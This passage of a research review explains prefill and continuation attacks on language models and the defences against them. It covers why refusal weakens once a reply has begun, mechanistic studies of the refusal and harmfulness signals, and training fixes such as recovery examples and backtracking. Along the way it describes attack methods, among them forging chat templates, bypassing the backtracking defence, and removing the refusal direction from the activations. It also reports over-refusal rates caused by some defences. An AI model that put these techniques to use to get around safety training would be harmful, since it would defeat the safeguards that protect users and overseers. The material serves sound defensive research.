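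Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. With ordinary prefills, it detected the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in another 12%. Across all eight models and all conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Resistance is the more useful measure for a defence, because a model that correctly disowns a harmful opening may already have continued it.

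Detection and resistance also depend on different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted text in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, with little effect on resistance. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text went against the model's preference. So a model can return to its usual answer without recognising the insertion, and an attacker can't necessarily prevent this by copying the model's style. Questions about games can't show whether a model would return to refusing a harmful request in the same way.

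When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in the system prompt that someone might have inserted text into its replies, detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. However, when the earlier reply was the model's own, the warning raised the share of cases in which it abandoned that reply's position from 1% to 12%. A provider can add such a warning without retraining the model.

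Some of the detection relies on formatting traces that a careful attacker would not leave. The researchers could not insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put it in the visible reply, inside a thinking tag that Claude rarely writes when answering a casual question. When Claude detected these insertions, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd format or structure. In a separate test on longer transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to replies by GPT-5.2. Claude cited the tags as evidence, and removing them substantially changed the detection rates.

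Detection also depends on asking the model whether text was inserted. Given more room to reason or a fuller explanation of prefills, Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But when Wang and colleagues replaced a reply in an ordinary conversation and asked models to continue, almost none mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted. Asking would add a step to each request, and Edelman and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant instructions about how to answer.

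### Marking roles in training and architecture

Researchers have tried to fix the model itself since at least 2024, when *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues) described two attacks that break the chat template. In one, the user's text runs past the user's turn into the reply, which makes it a prefill. In the other, the attacker alters or omits the role markers. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, on examples of both attacks and compared it with two defences that don't require this training. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified the replies as harmful or not. MT-Bench scores helpfulness in conversation out of ten.

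| Defence | ASR, same short opening for all requests | ASR, opening tailored to each request | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 88.5% | 6.28 |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 63.3% | 86.2% | 6.07 |
| Safer choice of tokens (SafeDecoding) | 90.0% | 83.7% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes over the data | 23.1% | 30.8% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.02 |

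Twenty passes of training nearly eliminated the attack and lowered the MT-Bench score by 4%. Jiang and colleagues consider that a serious loss, comparing it to a drop from the level of Llama-2-70B-Chat to below that of the much smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two other defences lost a similar amount of helpfulness and left most of the attacks working. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, so the table may not show the full loss of helpfulness. The test attacks had the same form as the training attacks. Training transferred poorly between forgeries in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, so an attacker who changes the form would probably succeed more than 1.9% of the time.

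Training can improve a model's scores without teaching it to use roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the system prompt priority over the user. They then added an instruction to ignore existing restrictions. The tuned model refused 99.8% of requests when this instruction came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt, which had the authority to give it. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. The model had apparently learned to react to the wording of the instruction, regardless of which role it came from.

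In experiments, a tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct model learned another shortcut, which was to treat whatever came nearest the start of the prompt as the privileged instruction. Placing harmless sentences before the real instruction cut the model's success on one test from 100% to below 50%.

One remedy changes the position numbers that tell a model the order of the tokens. Suppose the system message and its markers occupy positions 0 to 8. The user's message would normally begin at 9, but the software adds a gap of size d, so it begins at d + 9. The order within each message stays the same. After fine-tuning with the gap, the model separated system and user text better. A user can't remove the gap by typing.

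Other designs attach the role to every token. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second, learned list for the role:

eᵢ = T[xᵢ] + R[sᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, T contains the ordinary embeddings, and R contains one entry for each role. The label sᵢ is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's output. A word in a web page therefore has a different embedding from the same word in a user's message, even if the page imitates another role's markers. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds another set of learned role entries for a later component of the model. *ASIDE* (2025) leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and multiplies those of data by a fixed rotation matrix, so the role signal needs no learned parameters.

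Such a signal is harder to forge than a marker, but the model still has to learn to rely on it. According to Edelman and colleagues, the work on role embeddings and position gaps reports better resistance to prompt injection but doesn't test them against imitation markers, the obvious challenge.

A prefill attack would work as before if the server labelled the caller's opening as model output. If the server labelled it as user text instead, every token's label would match its true source, and developers could in principle keep harmless prefills such as "The answer is (". The model would need training to continue the caller's opening without trusting its content. With open weights, whoever runs the model sets the labels and can mark the opening as model output.

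## Why refusal weakens once a reply has begun

Safety training usually lowers the chance of a cooperative opening far more than it lowers P(c | x, o), the chance that harmful content follows such an opening. Researchers have measured this difference token by token and offered several explanations, which support different defences.

### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues introduced the term shallow alignment in 2024 to describe training that mainly changes the start of a model's reply. One clue was that models refused in such similar words. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

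The researchers then took base models, which had no safety training, and began their replies with the opening words of a refusal. Without an opening, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. With "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The longer opening lowered the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal usually continues as a refusal, and base models have learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to begin with those few words.

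To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions along the same harmful answers. At each token they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With A for the aligned model's next-token probabilities and B for the base model's,

D(A ‖ B) = Σ A(v) × ln [ A(v) / B(v) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly.

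Suppose that only two tokens could come next, one that refuses and one that complies. At the start of the reply, the base model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.10 and the aligned model gives it 0.99. The divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.22

Further into a harmful answer, the base model still gives the refusing token 0.10, but the aligned model now gives it only 0.12:

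0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.002

The second figure is about a thousand times smaller, and at that point the aligned model is almost as likely to comply as the base model.

In Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Consistent with this, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of the harmful answers.

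Newer models show the same weakness. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026, gave harmful answers to at most 1.3% of requests in each of three test sets. Starting its reply with one cooperative sentence raised the rates to 64–79%, and starting it with 500 tokens of a harmful answer raised them to 83–92%.

The divergence doesn't always fall to zero, however. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and about 0.5 around twenty tokens later. The tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Some of the late divergence may therefore be stylistic and have little to do with safety.

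### Why training rarely reaches later tokens

Developers usually teach refusal in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Qi and colleagues point out that neither method gives the model much practice at stopping a harmful answer partway through. People writing examples have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little to penalise.

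In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Training changes a model's weights by following the gradient of an objective, here the expected harm of a reply. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect that harm. Young proves that each position's contribution to the gradient is a covariance, which depends on how strongly the choice of the next token is related to the harm expected afterwards.

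A case with two possible tokens makes this concrete. The model picks token a with probability p and token b otherwise, and the expected harm is h(a) after the first and h(b) after the second. Let q be the probability that a reply sampled in training reaches this point at all. The gradient with respect to the model's relative preference for a is

q × p(1 − p) × [ h(a) − h(b) ]

At the first token of a reply, q is 1. If complying and refusing are equally likely and lead to harm of 1 and 0, the gradient is 0.25. Just after a harmful opening that the model produces once in 10,000 replies, q is 0.0001. If complying and refusing are still equally likely there, and a refusal would still prevent all the harm, the gradient is 0.000025. Once the harm no longer depends on what the model writes next, h(a) = h(b) and the gradient is zero. Young calls the point after which this is true the harm horizon.

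Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, so better optimisation of that objective would not remove it. The proof assumes that the first few tokens settle how harmful the whole reply will be. This is often untrue, because an answer that stops before the dangerous details does less harm than a complete one. Where the assumption fails, the rarity of harmful openings, expressed by q, better explains shallow alignment. Developers can make such openings less rare by adding them to the training data, a remedy Qi and colleagues tested.

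Supervised fine-tuning needs a different argument, because the model is trained on every token of the example refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little because the base model can already predict them. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the training signal that raises that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets about a hundredth of the signal that a token with a probability near 0 would get.

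Their proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 256 harmful requests with two Llama base models. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. Pushes towards different wordings of a refusal may partly cancel out, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof explains why later tokens have less effect, but it doesn't show that they have almost none.

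Young's analysis also leads to a testable prediction. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training aimed at the first few tokens will also incidentally change the model's predictions for later ones. The late KL divergence should then be above zero, but the model should be no more likely than its base version to switch to a refusal. Bach and colleagues' late value of 0.5 agrees with the first half. Testing the second half would require comparing how often the two versions switch to a refusal after harmful openings of different lengths.

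Training seems to change a model most at the point where it decides whether to help, rather than at the first few tokens as such. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding. This model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so an attacker who can write that token may still gain some control over the answer.

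### The harmfulness signal survives

A model might continue a harmful answer because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, or because it detects the harm but does not refuse. To tell which is happening, researchers distinguish the internal activity that shows the model has detected a harmful request (the harmfulness signal) from the activity that makes it decline (the refusal signal).

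Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, applied a linear probe to the activations at the last prompt token in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. A short cooperative prefill cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%. The requests the model answered after the prefill had an average harmfulness score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

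Kwon notes that the prefill could not have changed those scores. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the reply can't alter the prompt's activations. The experiment does show that a strong harmfulness signal in the prompt isn't enough to produce a refusal.

The signal still has some influence. When the reply began with a weaker, noncommittal opening, the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29, and it was more likely to refuse requests with higher harmfulness scores. The relationship was modest, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer, and the sample of 70 requests was small.

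A monitor built from the probe could miss harmful requests that are worded differently from its training examples. The probe's average score was 0.97 on harmful requests from AdvBench, the source of those examples, but only 0.49 on unsafe XSTest prompts, which have different wording. Adding a second source of harmful examples raised the score on unsafe prompts, but it also raised the share of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts that the probe flagged from 12% to 64%.

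### Where in the reply refusal fails

To find where the attack takes effect, Kwon used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Kwon strengthened the harmfulness signal at chosen positions in the reply, covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens, and recorded how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused.

| Where Kwon strengthened the signal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
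| Onset of the reply only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The first half worked as well as the whole stretch, while the second half had almost no effect. The second half begins only about eight tokens after the prefill, so the experiment did not test what happens hundreds of tokens into an answer. Strengthening the signal in the prefill was also essential. When Kwon strengthened it only in the generated tokens, refusal stayed at 3% or below.

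Part of the recovery came from simply disturbing the model. On requests that Kwon had not used to find the harmfulness direction, strengthening that signal made the model refuse 42% of them, while a random change of the same size made it refuse 13%.

Kwon got better results with a broader change to the activations. He measured the average difference between Qwen's activations during normal refusals and during attacked replies, then added that difference during the first half of new attacked replies. Qwen's refusal rate rose to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The same procedure raised refusal to 69% in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. When harmless requests had the same prefill, Qwen's refusal rate rose only from 12% to 18%. The harmfulness signal is evidently only part of what produces refusal in a model's activations.

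Kwon then tested how the prefill keeps its influence. A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, so Kwon blocked the early generated tokens from attending to the prefill. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful procedural content fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusal was 1% and the harmful share was 50%.

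The most informative comparison used the base version of the same model, which has no safety training. Blocking attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, harmful content fell from 68% to 30% with blocking and to 66% with the control. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through ordinary conditioning on earlier text, which language models tend to continue with or without safety training.

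Safety training still matters. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusal tokens in the chat model as in the base model. But three quarters of the chat model's replies still contained no refusal, so the prefill must also act through other routes. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention removed the harmful content without clearly bringing back refusals. A defence that weakens the prefill's influence may therefore also need a way to make the model refuse.

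### Refusal-state erosion

Yang and colleagues tracked both signals through the reply using the Jacobian lens, a method that translates the model's activations into the words they tend to make more likely later. A refusal score measures how far the activations point towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness score does the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of zero is the average for harmless conversations, and each unit is one standard deviation.

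Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the same cooperative opening for 572 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 383 times and failed 189 times. The table shows the average scores at one layer.

| Signal | Outcome of attack | Start of prefill | End of prefill | During the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
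| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal score fell by 0.85 over the prefill and the harmfulness score by only 0.25. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion. They describe the refusal score as falling to the harmless average by the end of the prefill, but at this layer it was still 0.72 then and neared zero only once the model was writing its own text.

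The contrast between the signals also depends on where the measurement starts. In failed attacks, the refusal and harmfulness signals fall by almost the same amount (1.89 and 1.81) from the assistant header to the end of the prefill. But the header has its own harmless baseline, so a drop between the header and the reply is hard to interpret. The figures within the prefill give a fairer comparison.

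A falling score may also reflect the words at that position more than the state of a refusal mechanism. Kwon tracked a related measure, based on the harmfulness probe, that was 2.80 at the start of normal replies and 0.22 under attack. An unrelated, cheerful opening that promised a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82. The choice of words could also explain some of the decline that Yang and colleagues measured.

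Successful and failed attacks scored differently during the prefill even though the opening was identical, so wording can't explain it. The difference was already present at the first token, which suggests that some requests start with a stronger refusal signal and keep more of it. The gap during the model's own text is weaker evidence, because a model writing a refusal will score highly on refusal words. These are all correlations, but Yang and colleagues tested the causal claim by restoring the signal with their defence, J-Anchor.

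### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that decide the outcome. They examined attention heads, the small units within each layer that each carry out their own attention operation. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 of them. To study the relocated request, they used a technique called path patching. It runs the model on the ordinary and the relocated version of the prompt, copies one head's output from one run into the other, and measures the effect on the next token. Each head's score is

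Δ = D(P_clean ‖ P_attack) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

where P_clean, P_attack and P_patched are the next-token probabilities with the suffix in the user's turn, with the suffix relocated, and after the copy. Deng and colleagues read a high score as a sign that the head brings an attacked model back towards refusal. That reading works if the copy goes from the clean run into the attacked run. They describe the opposite direction, in which a head with no effect would get the highest score. This may only be a slip in the description, and their later tests alter the heads directly.

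A few heads stood out, mostly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. The researchers set the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero during attacks. They called a head a safety head if attack success rose and a continuation head if it fell. They also multiplied the outputs of these heads by five, which gave the following attack success rates.

| Heads multiplied by five | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
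|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| One safety head | 11.7% | 21.0% | 41.0% |
| Three safety heads | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| One continuation head | 53.9% | 53.0% | 88.0% |
| Three continuation heads | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

Multiplying a single continuation head's output by five more than tripled attack success on AdvBench. This change is large and artificial, so the result shows that the head can affect attack success, but not that it normally does.

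Deng and colleagues next tested whether the safety heads detect harm or produce refusals. They asked the model to give an accepting word if a request was harmful and a refusing word if it was harmless. A model that detects harm can pass this test, but one with a strong tendency to refuse will give the wrong word for harmful requests.

Llama-2-7B-Chat normally identified 89.0% of harmful requests, but only 51.5% with its safety heads switched off. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified 97.1% with or without them, but its score fell to 44.6% when the researchers multiplied its safety heads by five. These heads appear to help recognise harm in the Llama model but to drive refusal in the Qwen model, where amplifying them makes the model give the refusing word even when the accepting word is correct. This supports treating harm recognition and refusal as separate signals, and it means that the term "safety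 head" covers different functions in different models.

### A few heads or ordinary conditioning

Deng and colleagues explain the attack as a competition between a few attention heads that promote continuing and a few that promote safety. Kwon found no such compact mechanism. Removing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left the refusal rate unchanged, and so did removing all the attention in a middle layer. Removing attention from the first layer, or from every layer, turned the output into gibberish. The best single direction in the activations predicted whether the model would refuse after the weaker opening with an AUROC of only 0.73, compared with about 0.85 for a probe using all the activations.

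The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Kwon removed heads while the model was refusing every direct request. If a model refuses by a wide margin, removing one head may reduce the margin without changing any answers. Deng and colleagues removed heads during attacks that worked only some of the time, when a small change could change the result. They also used a different kind of opening. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Kwon also found no single decisive component in Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the models Deng and colleagues tested.

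Both accounts trace the tendency to continue to ordinary language-model training, but they differ on whether a few heads control the outcome. Kwon's comparison with base models is the stronger evidence about the source of the tendency, because Deng and colleagues tested only chat models. Deng and colleagues do have a useful control for the importance of particular heads. A steering defence built from the heads they had identified cut attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10% in the Llama model, but the same method with random heads cut it only to 53%. Most plausibly, continuation is a general tendency of language models, and some heads influence it more than others. Neither study tested individual neurons or the finer features that researchers can extract from activations, so a compact mechanism could still exist there.

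A direct test would use one model and an opening weak enough that the model refuses about half the time. Researchers would remove the proposed safety and continuation heads, without amplifying any, and compare the effect with that of removing equally active heads chosen at random. The replies would need to be long enough to show whether the model stops complying partway through. If a handful of heads accounted for most of the change, that would favour Deng and colleagues' account, whereas an effect that grew only gradually as researchers removed more heads would suggest that refusal is distributed, as Kwon proposes.

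Running the same test on the base version would show what safety training adds. If the continuation heads serve a general function, they should also continue harmful text in the base model and harmless openings in both versions. Kwon also suggests training matched copies of a model with shallow and deep alignment, then blocking attention to the prefill in each. The results would affect the choice of defence. If a few heads control refusal, strengthening them might be enough, but anyone running open weights would need to disable only those heads. If refusal is distributed across the model, a defence would have to change the model more broadly.

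## Training models to refuse after a harmful opening

Ordinary safety training almost never includes harmful openings, but developers can add them through recovery examples, each of which contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Qi and colleagues described the basic method in 2024, and most later training methods extend it.

### The recovery-example objective

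Write x for a harmful request, h for a harmful answer to it and r for a refusal. The developer picks a number k, gives the model the request followed by the first k tokens of h, and trains it to continue with r. Harmless requests x′ with ordinary replies y′ make up the rest of the data, so that the model keeps answering normal questions. Training minimises

L = α × mean[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × mean[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

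The loss on a reply, −log P, is close to zero if the model already gives the reply a high probability, and large if it doesn't. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. Half the time they used k = 0, which is an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew k uniformly from 1 to 100. Ordinary refusals and recoveries therefore each get 10% of the weight, and harmless replies get the other 80%.

Suppose the refusal is "I cannot help with that.", which is six tokens if the full stop is its own token. The table shows which tokens count towards the loss.

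| Part of the sequence | k = 0 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Request and assistant header | No loss | No loss |
| First 20 tokens of the harmful answer | Absent | No loss |
| The six tokens of the refusal | Loss on each | Loss on each |

The harmful tokens are there only as context. A loss on them would teach the model to write them.

Some invented probabilities show where the training has its effect. At the start of a reply, let the model give "I" a probability of 0.98 and each later token of the refusal 0.95. The loss for k = 0 is

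−ln 0.98 − 5 × ln 0.95 ≈ 0.28

After 20 harmful tokens, "I" might have a probability of only 0.001, though the rest of the refusal is as predictable as before once it has begun:

−ln 0.001 − 5 × ln 0.95 ≈ 7.16

The whole difference comes from one token, the one where the reply turns from compliance to refusal.

Developers have to make these training examples by joining a harmful opening to a refusal, because, as Qi and colleagues note, a text that switches to a refusal in the middle of a step is not coherent.

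Qi and colleagues tried the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already safety-trained, using only 256 examples, each made up of a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The harmless training data consisted of instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with replies the same model had generated before the extra training. They then started the model's reply to each of 330 test requests with the opening of a harmful answer, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

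| Harmful tokens prefilled | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This was a strong result for 2024, given how little data the training used. As expected, the training also helped against attacks that don't use a prefill. The attack success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% for optimised suffixes on AdvBench, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for varied sampling settings on the 330 requests.

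The model lost little helpfulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval doesn't measure over-refusal. The test's four prefill lengths were also within the range used in training, and longer prefills are a harder test.

### Practising the switch at every position

A recovery example trains the model to switch to refusal at one point, after token k. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) trained the switch at every token position. Its authors had tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 800 attack prompts and found refusal words in 480 replies. In 478 of those, the words appeared within the first five tokens.

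Their objective keeps the recovery example, with k now drawn from the whole length of the harmful answer, and adds a second term:

L = −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position t in the harmful answer. If that answer has 100 tokens, training teaches the model to produce "sorry" at 100 positions, starting with the first. As before, the loss excludes the harmful tokens themselves.

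The researchers trained Llama-3 and Mistral models of several sizes on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, and a Llama model they had tuned to be harmful wrote the harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the replies to 200 test requests.

Two of the six attacks in the test show what each term contributes. The first, which is the closest of the six to a continuation attack, removes the chat template's markers so that the model continues the text much as a base model would. The second asks the model to complete a computer program in which the harmful request becomes clear only as the code grows. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-70B.

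| Training | Markers removed | Request hidden in code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| With recovery examples | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

Training on recovery examples gave no protection against the code attack, where the harmful text looks unlike anything in the training data. Training the model to refuse at every position helped a lot, but the attack still worked about one time in five.

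An obvious way to attack this defence is to supply an opening that apologises and then offers the answer anyway. Yuan and colleagues tried one such opening, and the model responded safely to every request. Other wordings might work better, and Yuan and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out adaptive attacks.

The average score on the three helpfulness tests (mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions) fell only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4. But the model refused 64.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 18.8%, so a developer who ran only the helpfulness tests would have missed a serious over-refusal problem.

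Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced the over-refusal rate to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate (ASR) across the six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The reduction in over-refusal seems worth the increase in ASR, but it could be smaller on other kinds of harmless requests, because the researchers measured it on the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble the ones they added.

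### Discarding the harmful opening

After a successful recovery, the harmful opening is still part of the reply. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, let the model withdraw it by adding a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, and may help the model identify what went wrong.

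Training has two stages. The first is close to the recovery objective, with the reset token placed in front of the safe reply:

−log P(reset, r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

The researchers chose k by drawing random openings of the harmful answer until Llama Guard 2 rated one unsafe, so that the model would not learn to reset after a few harmless words.

The second stage applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to two kinds of reply pairs. In the first kind, the preferred reply has an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the rejected reply is the full unsafe reply. The second kind discourages needless resets. The preferred reply is a safe reply, and the rejected one has a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe reply.

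Zhang and colleagues started from base models because the chat versions already had safety training, which would have confounded the comparison. They used about 12,300 pairs of ordinary replies and 1,400 safety pairs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the model's reply is prefilled with a short cooperative opening.

| Model | Ordinary training, both stages | Backtracking, first stage only | Backtracking, both stages |
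|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 22.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.0% | 25.2% | 2.6% |

After both stages, the Llama model reset in 98.9% of the attacked replies. Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, picked the unsafe openings and evaluated the results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what that classifier labels safe.

Helpfulness, as measured by MT-Bench, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for the Llama model and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for the Gemma model. On harmful prompts, resetting made users of the Llama model wait about a second longer for the first word that wasn't discarded, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this delay with little loss of safety. On ordinary prompts, the model reset so rarely that its speed hardly changed.

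Zhang and colleagues also built an attack against their own defence. It searches for a suffix that makes a harmful answer likely and a reset unlikely at every token. It succeeded on 21.0% of requests to the Llama model, compared with 73.0% without backtracking. AutoDAN, an existing method that evolves long jailbreak prompts and doesn't account for resets, succeeded more often, at 37.0%. The researchers suggest that its prompts were too different from the model's training data.

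The reset-token defence assumes that an attacker cannot change the probability of the reset token. A hosted service can ensure this, but someone running the model on their own hardware can block the token, although the model might still refuse without it. Training on recovery examples cannot be disabled in this way because it does not rely on a special token.

Newer versions delete only part of the reply. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that deleting pages of good text because of one bad sentence is wasteful, so it lets the model return to any earlier point. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model first produces a token for the type of violation and then another for how far to go back. Partial deletion suits accidental lapses in long, otherwise harmless replies. Prefill attacks are usually meant to produce an answer that is harmful throughout, so there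 is less good text to keep.

### Adding unlearning

Recovery examples raise the probability of a refusal without directly attacking the harmful answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, do both at once. To the recovery loss they add an unlearning term, which penalises the model for giving the harmful answer a high probability. Let ρ be the probability of the harmful answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The extra term is

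U = (2/β) × log(1 + ρ^β)

With the paper's setting of β = 0.5, training begins at ρ = 1 and U ≈ 2.77. Once the harmful answer is a hundred times less likely, ρ = 0.01 and U ≈ 0.38. Meanwhile, the gradient of U with respect to the answer's log-probability, 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), falls from 1 to about 0.18. This decrease matters because training that keeps lowering the probability of harmful text at full strength tends to damage the rest of the model.

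A second version also gives more weight to the tokens in a refusal that do the real work, such as "cannot". For each token, the weight is

w = (P* / P_ref)^(1/τ)

where P* is the token's probability under a model with preference training for safety, and P_ref is its probability under the reference model. With τ = 5, a token that the safety-trained model makes 32 times more likely gets a weight of 2.

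The researchers generated the harmful training answers with a copy of the model that they had jailbroken by fine-tuning. They tested prefills of 3 to 25 tokens on held-out requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful instructions, and a language model judged the replies. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Prefill ASR | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
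|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| Recovery and unlearning | 5.5% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| Recovery, unlearning and token weights | 3.4% | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the recovery examples. Unlearning and token weights together lowered the rate from 7.1% to 3.4%, and from 1.0% to 0.5% on Gemma-2-2B. DPO did worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to DPO rewarding the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, so that once the gap is wide enough, training largely stops raising the refusal's probability.

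The XSTest column is harder to interpret because the refusal rate is surprisingly high, at 40.9%, before any extra training. XSTest also contains unsafe prompts, which a model ought to refuse, and including them would produce a rate of about this size, although Zhao and colleagues describe the queries as benign. The differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Recovery examples added no refusals, and the full method added about three percentage points.

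Zhao and colleagues suspect that some over-refusal comes from the random choice of k. If k is small, the first few words of a harmful answer may be innocent, and the model then learns to refuse after them. The backtracking method avoids this problem by using Llama Guard to select openings. Nearly all the protection appeared in the first of ten passes over the data, and over-refusal stayed level or fell during the other nine.

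### Training with the refusal signal removed

An attacker with open weights can do more than write a prefill. Researchers have found that a single direction in a model's activations goes a long way towards controlling whether it refuses. To estimate this refusal direction, they subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. If u is that direction scaled to length 1 and a is the model's activation at some token, the attacker can remove it with

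a′ = a − (u · a)u

If the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, a = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0) would give a′ = (0, 4). This removes the part of a that points towards refusal and leaves the rest unchanged.

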